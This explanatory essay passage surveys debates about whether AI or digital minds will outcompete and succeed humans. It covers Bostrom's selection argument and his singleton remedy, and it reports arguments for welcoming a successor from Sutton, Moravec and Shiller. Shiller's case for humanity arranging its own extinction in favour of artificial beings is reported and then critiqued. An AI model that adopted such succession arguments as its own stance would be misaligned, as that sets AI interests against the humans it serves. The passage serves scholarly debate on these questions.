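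Suppose two equally large groups of digital workers compete. One spends all its income on making copies and doubles in size every year. The other spends some of its income on music and friendship, so it grows only 1.9-fold each year. The second group makes up about 7 percent of the population after 50 years and less than 1 percent after 100, so almost nobody listens to music by then. This happens even though the second group has grown enormously and neither group has attacked the other.

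Enjoyment might survive if it still had a use. People who play together learn to trust each other, and a talent for music or humour can show that someone has ability to spare. But Bostrom thought that digital minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities. He predicted neither outcome. He wanted to weaken the belief that evolution will turn out well if left alone, and he thought there was no strong evidence either way.

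His remedy was to change what competition rewards. In the example, a tax that cut the first group's growth to 1.9-fold a year would keep the two groups equal. The tax would have to apply everywhere, because one untaxed country full of copying workers would soon outgrow the rest. Bostrom therefore argued that lasting control would require what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a tyranny with no rival left to overthrow it. The remedy would also have to come before the beings it was meant to restrain became too powerful.

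Sutton and Bostrom both start from the fact that nobody is in charge of the whole world. Sutton sees this as a reason to expect succession, while Bostrom thinks people might change it.

### Reasons to welcome a successor

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, whether or not that is good for anyone. The fungus that kills frogs is well adapted, but that doesn't make the loss of the frogs an improvement. So even if machines were certain to outcompete humans, that alone would be no reason to help them.

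Those who welcome succession have other reasons. Sutton thinks that people should be proud to bring about a great change in the history of the universe, and that they can choose to see AI as their offspring. Parents don't usually want their children to stay less capable than they are. Moravec thought that machines would carry on human culture and take it to places where human bodies can't survive.

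*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that people have a strong moral reason to greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so with little sacrifice. Engineers may one day be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives. In that case, Shiller argues, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that those beings can have the planet's resources. Nobody would have to die early, because people could stop having children.

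Shiller's conclusion depends on the new beings having lives that are good for them, and nobody knows how to test whether a machine feels anything. A mistake about this could produce Bostrom's first outcome, a busy world with nobody in it to enjoy anything. Many people would also consider the loss of children and a human future very great, but Shiller's argument works only if that loss is small. And someone who thinks that happy machines would be a good thing could support creating them alongside humans.

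Calling the change evolution can also make it seem that nobody is responsible for it. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, refuses to describe people and AI as co-evolving for this reason. Engineers know they are building something and can decide to build it differently, so in her view they have a kind of responsibility that nobody has for true evolution.
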